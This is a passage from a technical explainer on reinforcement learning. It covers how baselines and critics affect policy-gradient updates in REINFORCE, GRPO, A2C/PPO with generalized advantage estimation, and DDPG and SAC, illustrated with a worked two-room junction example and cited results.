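Variance does not explain all of this. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed this by comparing baselines that give the same variance. Because the variance is quadratic in the baseline, two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value give equal variance. The first task had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose the best action less than 1 per cent of the time. All 15 runs reached the best action with a baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance value. Some runs settled on the second-best action with a baseline 0.5 below it, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline itself.

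This happens because the baseline affects the sign of the updates. When the baseline is low, most returns exceed it, so updates usually make the action just taken more likely. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline usually makes that action less likely, so the agent keeps trying other actions for longer.

Critics with different errors can give equal variance but opposite updates after the same action. A critic that underrates R at 1 values the 50/50 junction at 3.5, and one that overrates R at 7 values it at 6.5. Both values are 1.5 away from the best baseline, so the variance is equal. A right turn returns 4, which is above the first baseline and below the second. The critic that underrates R therefore makes another right turn more likely, while the one that overrates R makes it less likely. As a result, a run of unlucky right turns can reinforce itself only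 with the critic that underrates R.

Chung and colleagues proved that such a run can last for ever. Their proofs concern natural policy gradient, a variant that, for simple policies like this one, divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and a fixed negative baseline, there is a positive probability that the agent chooses the worse action at every step. In simulations with a baseline of −1, between 5 and 22 per cent of runs ended on the worse action, and larger step sizes made this more common. Chung and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which the minimum-variance baseline can fail while a higher-variance baseline succeeds with probability 1. The successful baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, so every sampled update favours the best action. At the junction, any baseline between 4 and 6 has this property.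 The misjudged critic's estimate is never in that range, although the true state value always is.

The danger is milder for ordinary policy gradient, which Chung and colleagues prove converges to the better of two actions. But when the baseline was negative, they observed runs that stayed near the worse action for a long time. The pattern also appeared in a larger task, a grid of four rooms in which the agent had to cross rooms with goals worth 0.3 or 0.6 to reach a goal worth 1. Policies became nearly deterministic sooner with lower baselines, and the lowest baseline produced a policy that reached no goal. The experiment used exact action values, so errors in estimating the return cannot explain the difference.

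*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the state value in particular works well as a baseline. The paper studies natural policy gradient with one sampled action per update, and finds that the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without the baseline. Without a baseline, the agent can settle permanently on a worse action, but with the true state value as the baseline, it reaches the best policy with probability 1. The baseline makes this difference by limiting how aggressively the updates commit the agent to an action it has happened to repeat, rather than by reducing variance. As that action's probability approaches 1, the state value approaches the action's reward, so the difference between them shrinks and the updates get smaller. The probability of choosing another action then falls slowly enough that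 the agent always tries one eventually.

A policy can take a long time to shift to a better action. In one simulation with noisy rewards, the policy started with 88 per cent of its probability on an action worth 0.95 and took about eight million updates to shift to one worth 0.97.

The theorem assumes true state values, and Mei and colleagues leave the effect of estimated ones open. The junction example suggests that the direction of the error matters. If the critic underrates R at 1, the baseline falls towards 1 as the agent settles on turning right. The gap between the return and the baseline then approaches 3 instead of zero, so the pushes to the right are no longer limited by the shrinking gap that the theorem relies on.

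### Replacing the critic with a group average

Many developers of language models have dropped the learned critic but kept the baseline. One reason is the memory and compute a critic requires, since it is typically as large as the model it helps to train, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and uses their average reward as the baseline. If three of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.375. Each correct response then has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, and every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage.

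When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that the current model therefore learns nothing from prompts that are far too easy or far too hard for it.

The group average is not strictly a valid baseline, because it includes the reward of the response it is compared with. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives that this multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/N$ in a group of $N$. In groups of two at the junction, both attempts go the same way half the time, and the gradient is then zero. Otherwise the average return is 5 and the gradient is 0.5, so the expected gradient is 0.25, half the correct value. Leaving each attempt's own return out of its baseline doubles the advantages and restores the expected gradient to 0.5.

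The shrinkage is usually harmless. Han and Hu (2026) observe in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that including a response's own reward in the baseline changes the gradient only by a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. If group sizes vary, the factor varies too, and prompts with small groups count for less. Leaving out the response's own reward makes the baseline exactly valid, provided that the algorithm samples responses to the same prompt independently.

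Besides subtracting a baseline, the original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which enlarges the updates for prompts where the rewards barely differ. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the expected reward rather than the expected reward itself.

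Large systems often generate responses with one version of the policy and update another. The algorithm then multiplies each sample by an importance ratio, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. With exact ratios, the baseline still cancels. But exact ratios can be very large, so engineers often cap or clip them, and the baseline then no longer cancels.

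Suppose the samples at the junction came from an agent that went left half the time and right half the time, and the current policy goes left 60 per cent of the time. The exact ratios are 1.2 for left and 0.8 for right. If the algorithm caps the ratios at 1.1, a baseline $b$ adds $0.02b$ to the expected gradient, which is 0.1 for a baseline of 5 and 2.1 for a baseline of 105. The expected capped gradient is 0.36 without a baseline, so a baseline of −95 would make it negative, and the update would make the agent more likely to go right.

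Han and Hu show that subtracting the group average makes the expected update insensitive to constant shifts in the reward, even with capping, when the ratio applies to a whole response. If each token has its own ratio, the group average alone generally leaves a bias, which they remove by also subtracting the average weighted score at each token.

Mishra and colleagues identify two further faults, neither of which biases the expected gradient. The first is that GRPO rewards every token of a successful response equally, including filler. But a filler token also loses credit in failed responses, and with enough samples the gains and losses balance out unless the token affects the outcome. The second appears in tasks with several turns, where the group average estimates the value of the starting prompt instead of the current state. This makes the advantage estimate wrong and the updates noisier.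 Mishra and colleagues describe the error as a bias that grows from turn to turn, but by the proof above it cannot change the expected gradient, because the rewards already received and the value of the current state are fixed before the next action.

The noise is also small when groups are large. Zhou and colleagues show that, if each response's own reward is left out of the group average it is compared with, the GRPO gradient is an average over pairs of responses, where each pair contributes half the difference in reward times the difference in score. As the group grows, the gradient's error approaches that of an ideal algorithm that knows the true value of every prompt. Their main analysis leaves out the importance ratios and the division by the spread of rewards. The ideal algorithm also has only one value per prompt, so the result does not show that a group average matches a perfect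 critic that revises its estimate at every token.

Baselines cruder than a group average can also work in practice. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a constant instead. With a constant of 0, the model learns only from its correct answers, and with 1, only from its incorrect ones. Both reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO when all the samples came from the model being trained. This doesn't contradict the failures Chung and colleagues found, because their proofs use one sample per update, whereas a large batch keeps each update close to its expected value. Group averages also work outside language models. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) used them in place of PPO's learned critic and matched or exceeded PPO on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks.

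The learned critic still has advantages. It can estimate the value of a half-finished response, and it does not need a group of responses, so training does not have to wait for the slowest one. For these reasons Venkatraman and colleagues want to bring it back. One of their methods mixes the two baselines, giving the critic more weight when it predicts returns well.

### Deleting the critic

When a return differs from a baseline critic's estimate, training updates the critic, as in every agent that is still learning. The difference also updates the actor. With a baseline of 6.5, a left turn that earns 6 becomes slightly less likely, but a right turn that earns 4 moves the policy five times as far in the opposite direction. The average update is the same as with any other baseline, so raising the estimate does not set a higher target for the actor.

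This critic has no control over actions as they are chosen, because the actor computes its probabilities from $\theta$ alone. It influences the actor through training. Altering its estimates partway through training changes the sampled updates, and in the experiments of Chung and colleagues the choice of baseline changed how often runs ended on the wrong action. However, raising its estimate of a state's value, such as room R's, does not systematically make the agent more likely to go there, and can even help it to stop going there.

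The critic does not select actions, so deleting it at deployment leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. GRPO has no critic to delete, because its baseline is a group average computed only during each update. Deleting the critic matters only if training resumes. For an agent that goes left 90 per cent of the time, the expected gradient would stay at 0.18, but the variance of the gradient estimates would rise from 0.32 with the misjudged critic to 1.59 with no baseline.

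## Where the critics of A2C and PPO do change the expected update

A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) both train an actor with the help of a state-value critic. The critic serves as a baseline, as introductions to these algorithms often say. Venkatraman and colleagues note that it also supplies bootstrap targets, which are not covered by the proof that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. At the junction, the agent can learn from these targets to turn right.

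### An estimate that depends on the action

In its simplest form, A2C weights the score of each action by the one-step TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

In the one-step error $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the term $V(s_t)$ does not depend on the action, so it is a valid baseline and its errors do not change the expected update. The action does affect which state comes next, so errors in $V(s_{t+1})$ count for or against particular actions. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that the one-step error gives an unbiased gradient when the critic is exact and a biased one otherwise, and that $-V(s_t)$ does not contribute to the bias.

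Suppose the agent at J turns each way half the time, and the misjudged critic values J at 6.5. A left turn gives a TD error of $0 + 6 - 6.5 = -0.5$, and a right turn gives $0 + 7 - 6.5 = 0.5$. The scores are 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, so the sampled gradient is −0.25 whichever way the agent turns, and the update makes left less likely. This is the wrong direction, and because the sampled gradient has zero variance, averaging more samples would not correct it.

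For any policy, the expected gradient is $p(1-p)(6-7)$, where $p$ is the probability of going left. With full returns it was $p(1-p)(6-4)$. Bootstrapping has replaced the difference between the rooms' expected returns with the difference between the critic's estimates of them.

If the critic overrated rooms L and R by the same amount, say 3, both turns would gain the same credit and the expected gradient would be correct. But a finished run has a value of zero by definition, so a critic that overrates every unfinished state favours actions that keep the run going.

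The critic also keeps learning, which limits the effect of its errors. With a step size of 0.1, four visits to R lower its estimate of R from 7 to 5.97, and one-step updates then favour left. An overestimate tends to correct itself because it sends the agent to the misjudged room. Underestimates can last longer. If the critic valued R correctly at 4 but L at only 3, one-step updates would also push the agent right, and it would less and less often collect the rewards in L that could correct the error.

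A critic can also become wrong when the policy changes. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, tracked a PPO agent on a small version of the video game Breakout and found that action values shifted more between policy updates than advantages did. Their method, which learns the advantages directly, outperformed the standard PPO estimator in most of the environments they tested.

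Algorithms bootstrap despite the bias because bootstrapping usually reduces variance. If R gave a reward of 0 or 8 at random, using the full return would include all of that noise in the update, whereas the critic's estimate would be the same on every visit.

### Generalized advantage estimation

An algorithm can reduce the bias by waiting for more real rewards before it uses the critic. With $k$ rewards, the advantage estimate is

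$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l r_{t+l} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l \delta_{t+l}.$$

The two forms are equal because each intermediate state's value is added once and subtracted once. A2C commonly uses a small fixed number of steps. At the junction, two steps are enough to replace the estimate of 7 with the real reward of 4.

PPO usually uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which averages over all values of $k$. It gives the $k$-step estimate a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ occurs in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to

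$$(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l.$$

The average is therefore a discounted sum of TD errors:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

If the run ends, the estimate based on the full return gets all the remaining weight. At $\lambda = 1$ only that estimate is left, and the critic is purely a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula reduces to the one-step error.

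Before subtracting $V(J)$, GAE credits a right turn at the junction with $7(1-\lambda) + 4\lambda = 7 - 3\lambda$, where 7 is the one-step estimate and 4 is the full return. It credits a left turn with 6 for any $\lambda$ because the critic's value for L is correct. The expected gradient is therefore $p(1-p)(3\lambda - 1)$.

| λ | Credit for right | Credit for left | Expected gradient at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
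| 0 | 7 | 6 | −0.25 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 0.125 |
| 0.95 | 4.15 | 6 | 0.4625 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 |

When $\lambda$ is below 1/3, the critic's error makes the expected update push the policy right instead of left. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, the error only weakens the push to the left by 7.5 per cent.

Schulman and colleagues also interpret GAE as a change to the rewards. The reward for turning right becomes $7 - V(J)$, and the reward for the next step becomes $4 - 7 = -3$, because the critic predicted 7 and the actual reward is 4. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much of this later correction is included in the advantage estimate for turning right.

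The credit for turning right therefore depends on how far away the reward is. Suppose the agent has to take $k$ steps inside room R before the reward arrives, and the critic's estimate stays at 7 until then. The credit becomes $7 - 3\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it exceeds 6 once $k$ reaches 22, and the update again favours the wrong room. At 100 steps the credit is 6.98, so the real reward has almost no effect on it.

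In experiments with simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues got the best results on two-legged walking with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. They found the one-step version ($\lambda = 0$) too biased to work well. When the robot had to stand up from the floor, $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ worked about equally well. They also warn against updating the critic before the actor. If the critic has already fitted the latest batch perfectly, every TD error in the batch is zero and the actor learns nothing from it.

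Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured the bias by comparing PPO's updates with a reference policy gradient that they estimated from about two million runs. They describe an estimator by its alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient, and its noise scale $\nu$. For a batch of $B$ runs, the expected cosine is approximately

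$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, every PPO variant had lower alignment than GRPO from update 500 to update 5,000. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The variant that bootstrapped most heavily lost more alignment as training went on.

### Normalisation, clipping and shared layers

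Even at $\lambda = 1$, PPO as engineers usually run it departs from the policy gradient in the invariance proof.

Most implementations normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average acts much like another baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the whole batch, so it changes the size of an update but not its direction. In a large batch from the 50/50 junction, full returns give advantages that differ by 2, and one-step errors give advantages that differ by 1 in the wrong direction. Normalisation turns both pairs into +1 and −1. The expected gradient stays at 0.5 with full returns but doubles from −0.25 to −0.5 with one-step errors. Normalisation therefore doesn't correct the critic's bias and can enlarge it. The effect may be small in practice, because popular optimisers such as AdamW already make updates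 largely insensitive to the gradient's scale, as Wei and colleagues point out.

Clipping matters because PPO makes several updates from the same batch. It weights each sample by its importance ratio $\rho$ and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

With the typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a sample with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. The baseline can change the sign of the advantage and therefore which limit applies.

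Suppose PPO collected a batch at 50/50 and its updates have since raised the probability of left to 62 per cent. The ratios are now 1.24 for left and 0.76 for right. With full returns and the correct baseline of 5, left has an advantage of +1 and right has −1. Both are past their clipping limits, so the gradient is zero. With the critic's mistaken baseline of 6.5, both advantages are negative. The right turns are still past their limit, but the left turns now contribute, so the expected gradient is −0.12 and the policy moves back towards right. In this example, the error stops having an effect once the probability of left falls to 60 per cent, because the right turns then contribute again and the baseline cancels.

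A shared trunk lets the critic affect the policy independently of the advantage. The actor and critic then differ only in their output layers, or heads, so training the critic changes the features that the actor's head receives.

To see the effect, let the trunk produce a single feature $h = 1$ at J. The actor's head uses $h$ as the log-odds of left, which gives a 73.1 per cent chance of turning left. The critic's head multiplies $h$ by 6.5, so it values J at 6.5, although the true value under this policy is 5.46. If an update of the critic changes only the trunk, with a learning rate of 0.01, the average change in $h$ is

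$$0.01 \times (5.46 - 6.5) \times 6.5 \approx -0.07.$$

The probability of left falls to about 71.8 per cent, although the actor's loss did not contribute to the change. If the actor's head had used $-h$ instead, the same correction would have made left more likely. The direction of the change depends on how the two heads use the feature, not on which room the critic values more highly.

Sharing a trunk can also help the actor, since features that help predict reward may help choose actions. Schulman and colleagues suggested sharing in 2015 as a way to learn faster, but left open how to guarantee convergence. Engineers can keep the critic's training from changing the actor's features by using separate networks or by stopping the critic's gradient before it reaches the trunk.

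### Critics for long answers

The problem with distant rewards is easy to see in language models that reason at length, because an answer may run to thousands of tokens. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using standard PPO. Its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced the collapse to the critic's initialisation. Following common practice, they started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which had been trained to score only complete answers and gave lower scores to early, unfinished text. The critic's estimates therefore rose as an answer went on, even when the answer was no more likely to be correct. Each rise produced a positive TD error, and because a token's advantage sums the TD errors from that token onward, the earliest tokens got the largest advantages.

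VC-PPO pretrains the critic on full returns from the initial policy before the actor starts to learn. With this pretraining the collapse disappeared, which supports the diagnosis. The amount of pretraining also mattered. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 per cent with 100 and 25.1 per cent with 150, in each case after 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

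VC-PPO also uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic's targets and the actor's advantages. With the critic's fixed at 1, Yuan and colleagues varied the actor's:

| Actor's λ | AIME score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

The setting $\lambda = 1$, in which the critic is only a baseline, did worst. At $\lambda = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of about 0.00004, so early tokens learned almost entirely from changes in the critic's estimates. A pretrained critic was evidently accurate enough for this to help. Yuan and colleagues also argue that GAE adds no bias regardless of the value function, but this is wrong for $\lambda$ below 1, as the junction shows at $\lambda = 0$. Their derivation removes $-V(s_t)$ but leaves the estimates of later states inside the multi-step returns.

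A fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long answers differently, since the final reward fades with every token. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, adjust it to the length $l$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. VAPO combines this rule with six other changes to PPO, and the researchers removed them one at a time:

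| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ for actor and critic | 33 |
| Without λ adjusted to length | 45 |
| Without a raised upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Standard PPO | 5 |

Pretraining the critic mattered most. VAPO also beat DAPO, a critic-free method that scored 50, but the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect because VAPO makes other changes too. One is an extra loss that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and removing only that loss lowered the score by about 6 points.

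Wei and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, using the same actor objective for PPO and GRPO. They used VAPO's length rule with three values of $\alpha$. At the first token of a long answer, the real return has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$, 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.000045 for $\alpha = 0.1$. VAPO itself uses $\alpha = 0.05$, which makes the weight even smaller.

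In mathematics, with a three-billion-parameter model, the best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 answers. With 1,024 answers, GRPO scored 48.3 and the most heavily bootstrapped PPO variant scored 46.3, while the two less heavily bootstrapped variants were about level with GRPO. A critic that reduces noise but adds bias would be expected to produce this pattern, because a large batch removes only the noise. For agents that use a computer terminal over many turns, PPO beat GRPO at batch sizes of 128 and 512 and tied with it at 2,048.

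The best $\lambda$ may lie very close to 1. Venkatraman and colleagues compared 1 with 0.999888, and the lower setting earned clearly more reward in runs with two random seeds. At that setting, the final reward keeps about 40 per cent of its weight at the first of 8,192 tokens. In the junction example, that weight would credit the right turn with 5.8, still below the 6 for left. Many earlier comparisons tried only much lower values, such as 0.95, which give the final reward almost no weight at the first token.

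Two other papers from 2026 examine errors that remain after pretraining. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) identifies "value flattening", in which the critic's estimates miss real changes in value within an answer. If a critic gives every unfinished answer the same value $c$, a token $k$ steps before the final reward $R$ gets an advantage of $\lambda^k(R - c)$, so the actor learns almost nothing about early tokens when $\lambda$ is well below 1. To counter this, the paper trains the critic at only a few widely spaced tokens in each answer, which improved the actor in models with four and eight billion parameters. *TPPO* (2026) instead trains the critic to model how value changes along an answer, and reports better credit assignment across several settings of the actor's $\lambda$.

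A more accurate critic does not always produce a better actor. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, a critic given the reference solution explained 97 per cent of the variation in returns at the last token, compared with 53 per cent for an ordinary critic. The resulting models differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems. That test used $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives the real return at least half the weight, so the critic's errors could do less harm.

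*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) found that agents working over many turns were highly sensitive to the critic's initial bias. When a system crash cut a run short, setting the value of the last state to zero, which is usually also wrong but at least predictable, made the agent learn faster and succeed more often than using the critic's estimate.

The critic can also influence which problems the actor trains on. *S3AC* (2026) selects prompts partly by the critic's estimates of their difficulty. Errors in those estimates could then change what the actor learns even if every advantage were correct.

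### Influence without control

With bootstrapping, raising the critic's estimate of room R systematically pushes the agent towards R during training, which it did not do when the critic was only a baseline. Under GAE, each extra point in that estimate adds $1-\lambda$ to the credit for turning right, or $1-\lambda^k$ if the reward is $k$ steps further on. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this is 0.05 for the original junction and 0.99 for a reward 100 steps away. Clipping and shared layers also let the critic influence training, but they don't necessarily push the agent towards the rooms the critic ranks higher.

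The critic's estimates still don't affect which action the agent chooses when it acts, even if the critic shares a trunk with the actor. Changing the estimate for R from 7 to −100 would not change the agent's next turn. The answer about disagreement is also the same as for a baseline critic.

If one-step updates have taught the agent to turn right, however, that preference is stored in the actor's parameters. The agent will keep turning right until further training changes the actor, even if engineers correct the critic's estimate to 4 or delete the critic.

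## Critics whose gradient trains the actor: DDPG, TD3 and SAC

PPO's actor learns partly from the rewards the agent has collected and partly from the critic's estimates. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), its successor TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) and SAC (soft actor-critic) train the actor on the critic's estimates alone. Rewards affect the actor only by training the critic. Engineers use these algorithms mainly for continuous actions, such as a steering angle. At the junction, the inaccurate critic would train a DDPG actor to steer fully right.

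### Following the critic's slope

When actions are continuous, an agent cannot compute the critic's value for each one and take the highest. Dividing the range into a few settings helps little. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015), which introduced DDPG, gives the example of an arm with seven joints, which has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible actions with only three settings per joint. Searching the continuous range before every move would be too slow, so DDPG trains an actor to output one action to which the critic assigns a high value.

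Let $\mu_\theta(s)$ be the action that the actor outputs in state $s$. The critic's value for it is $Q(s, \mu_\theta(s))$. With the critic held fixed, this value depends on the actor's parameters $\theta$ only through the action, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, Q(s, \mu_\theta(s)) = \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}.$$

The first factor is how the action changes with the parameters $\theta$. The second is the critic's slope, or how its estimate changes with the action. Training averages the product of the two over many states and moves $\theta$ in that direction, which raises the critic's estimates for the actor's own actions.

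*Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Silver, Lever and colleagues, 2014) proved that the average in this formula is exactly the gradient of the expected return, provided the action values are the true ones and each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it (with discounting). The formula needs no extra term for the effect of changing $\theta$ on which states the agent visits later. Researchers had previously believed that a policy without randomness had no such gradient, or that computing it required a model of the environment.

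The deterministic gradient is also efficient because it does not require sampling actions. The policy gradients in the earlier sections have to sample actions to find out which are better, and when those actions are normally distributed, the noise in the gradient grows without limit as the policy becomes less random. On a one-step problem with 50 action dimensions, Silver and colleagues found that the deterministic gradient outperformed the stochastic version by several orders of magnitude.

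In the steering example, the action runs from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The true return is $4 + 2a$ and the critic's estimate is $7 - a$. Suppose the actor's only parameter is the action itself, limited to this range, and it starts at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1. The critic's slope is −1, so each update lowers the action by 0.1, and after five updates the agent steers fully right and earns 4. An actor following the true slope of +2 would steer fully left after three updates and earn 6.

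Adding 100 to every estimate at the junction doesn't change the actor's gradient there, because $107 - a$ has the same slope as $7 - a$. A critic that estimated $104 + 2a$ would be wrong by 100 everywhere and still give the actor the correct gradient. Any part of the estimate that depends only on the state drops out of the gradient, much as a baseline does. An error in that part can still affect the actor one step earlier, since overrating every action at a state makes the actions that lead there look better.

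Conversely, a critic's values can all be nearly right while its slope is wrong. For example, the estimate $4 + 2a + 0.1\sin(50a)$ is never more than 0.1 from the true value, but its slope swings between −3 and +7. An actor that starts at 0.5 and takes small steps stops at about 0.54, a local maximum of the estimate, and earns about 5.1 instead of 6.

Silver and colleagues warn that following an approximate critic's gradient may not increase the return. They describe critics that avoid this problem, whose form matches the actor's and whose gradient is as close as possible to the true one. Because the true gradient can't be observed, in practice algorithms fit the critic's values to rewards, and engineers rely on this to make the gradient roughly right.

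### DDPG's training loop

At each time step, DDPG does the following:

1. The actor outputs an action, the algorithm adds random noise to it, and the agent carries out the result.
2. The algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and computes a target for each stored action:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'\big(s', \mu'(s')\big).$$

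4. It moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$ by reducing the squared difference.
5. It moves the actor's parameters along the chain-rule gradient, averaged over the states in the batch.
6. It updates $Q'$ and $\mu'$, the target networks, which are slowly changing copies of the critic and actor.

The reward $r$ appears only in the critic's target. Step 5 uses the stored states but not the stored actions or rewards, because the critic can evaluate the action the actor would choose now. DDPG can therefore reuse old experience without the importance ratios that PPO needs.

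The target networks keep the critic's training targets from shifting quickly as the critic learns. Each update closes a small fraction $\tau$ of the gap between a target network's weights and those of the network it copies. With $\tau = 0.005$, a value used in TD3, closing half the gap takes about 140 updates. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG learned very poorly in many environments without target networks. With them, it learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks, and on some it beat a planner that had full access to the simulator's physics.

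The noise in step 1 lets the critic learn about slopes. Suppose the critic at the junction has the form $b + wa$, starts at $7 - a$, and learns only from an agent that always steers fully right, so every observation has $a = 0$ and a return of 4. These observations lower $b$ from 7 to 4 but never change $w$, because $w$ has no effect on the estimate at $a = 0$. The critic's estimate becomes correct for that action, but its slope is still −1, so the actor stays where it is. If noise moves the steering to 0.1, the return is 4.2 and the estimate is 3.9, and the correction raises $w$. With enough such observations, the slope turns positive and the actor moves left. Experience stored in the buffer before the actor reached the end of the range helps in the same way.

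### SAC and the value of randomness

DDPG's actor is deterministic apart from the added noise. SAC trains a random policy and rewards it for being random. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, define its objective as the sum, over the steps of a run, of

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\log \pi(a \mid s)].$$

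The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and the temperature $\alpha$ weights the entropy bonus. The bonus encourages exploration and helps keep the policy from settling on one action too early.

For given action values, the policy that does best on this objective is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)},$$

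and each update moves the actor towards it. At the junction with two actions and a temperature of 1, the misjudged critic gives a probability of turning right of

$$\frac{e^7}{e^6 + e^7} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73.$$

With the true values, the probability of the wrong turn would be $e^4/(e^4+e^6) \approx 0.12$. The critic's error makes that turn about six times as likely and lowers the expected return from 5.76 to 4.54. Adding 100 to both estimates again leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{100}$ cancels.

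| Temperature | Probability of right, misjudged critic | Probability of right, true values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

A high temperature limits both the harm from a bad estimate and the benefit of a good one. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by 10, so the first version of SAC was sensitive to reward scale. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by automatically adjusting the temperature to keep the policy's average entropy near a chosen level.

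With continuous actions SAC also uses the critic's slope. It writes the random action as a function of the actor's output and separate noise, for example $a = m + \sigma\varepsilon$, where the actor outputs $m$ and $\sigma$, and $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution. This is called reparameterisation. Once $\varepsilon$ is drawn, the action is an ordinary function of $m$ and $\sigma$, and the chain rule applies as in DDPG. The actor's parameters move to increase

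$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[Q(s, m + \sigma\varepsilon) - \alpha \log \pi(m + \sigma\varepsilon \mid s)\big].$$

In the steering example, the critic's slope of −1 pushes $m$ to the right. The slope has no average effect on $\sigma$, which the entropy term increases. If the policy could be any distribution between 0 and 1, then at a temperature of 1 the critic's mistaken values would produce an average steering of 0.42, compared with 0.66 under the true values. The error therefore shifts SAC's policy partway to the right, whereas it moves DDPG's actor all the way to the right.

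When actions are discrete, the critic has no gradient with respect to the action. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* that SAC then usually weights the gradient of each action's log-probability by the critic's estimate, as an ordinary policy gradient does with the return.

SAC's critic estimates the return plus the entropy bonuses from later steps. With correct estimates, it would value the junction at about 6.13 at a temperature of 1, which is more than any reward available there. The extra comes from the bonus for not always turning left. Engineers often test the finished agent using its average action instead of a random sample, which Haarnoja and colleagues found generally earned more reward.

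### How an actor finds the critic's errors

The critic's estimate is the true value plus an error. An actor trained to increase the estimate moves towards actions with high true values, but also towards actions with large positive errors. In the steering example, the error is $3 - 3a$, which rises from 1.5 at the starting point to 3 when steering fully right, so the actor ends at the action whose value the critic overestimates most.

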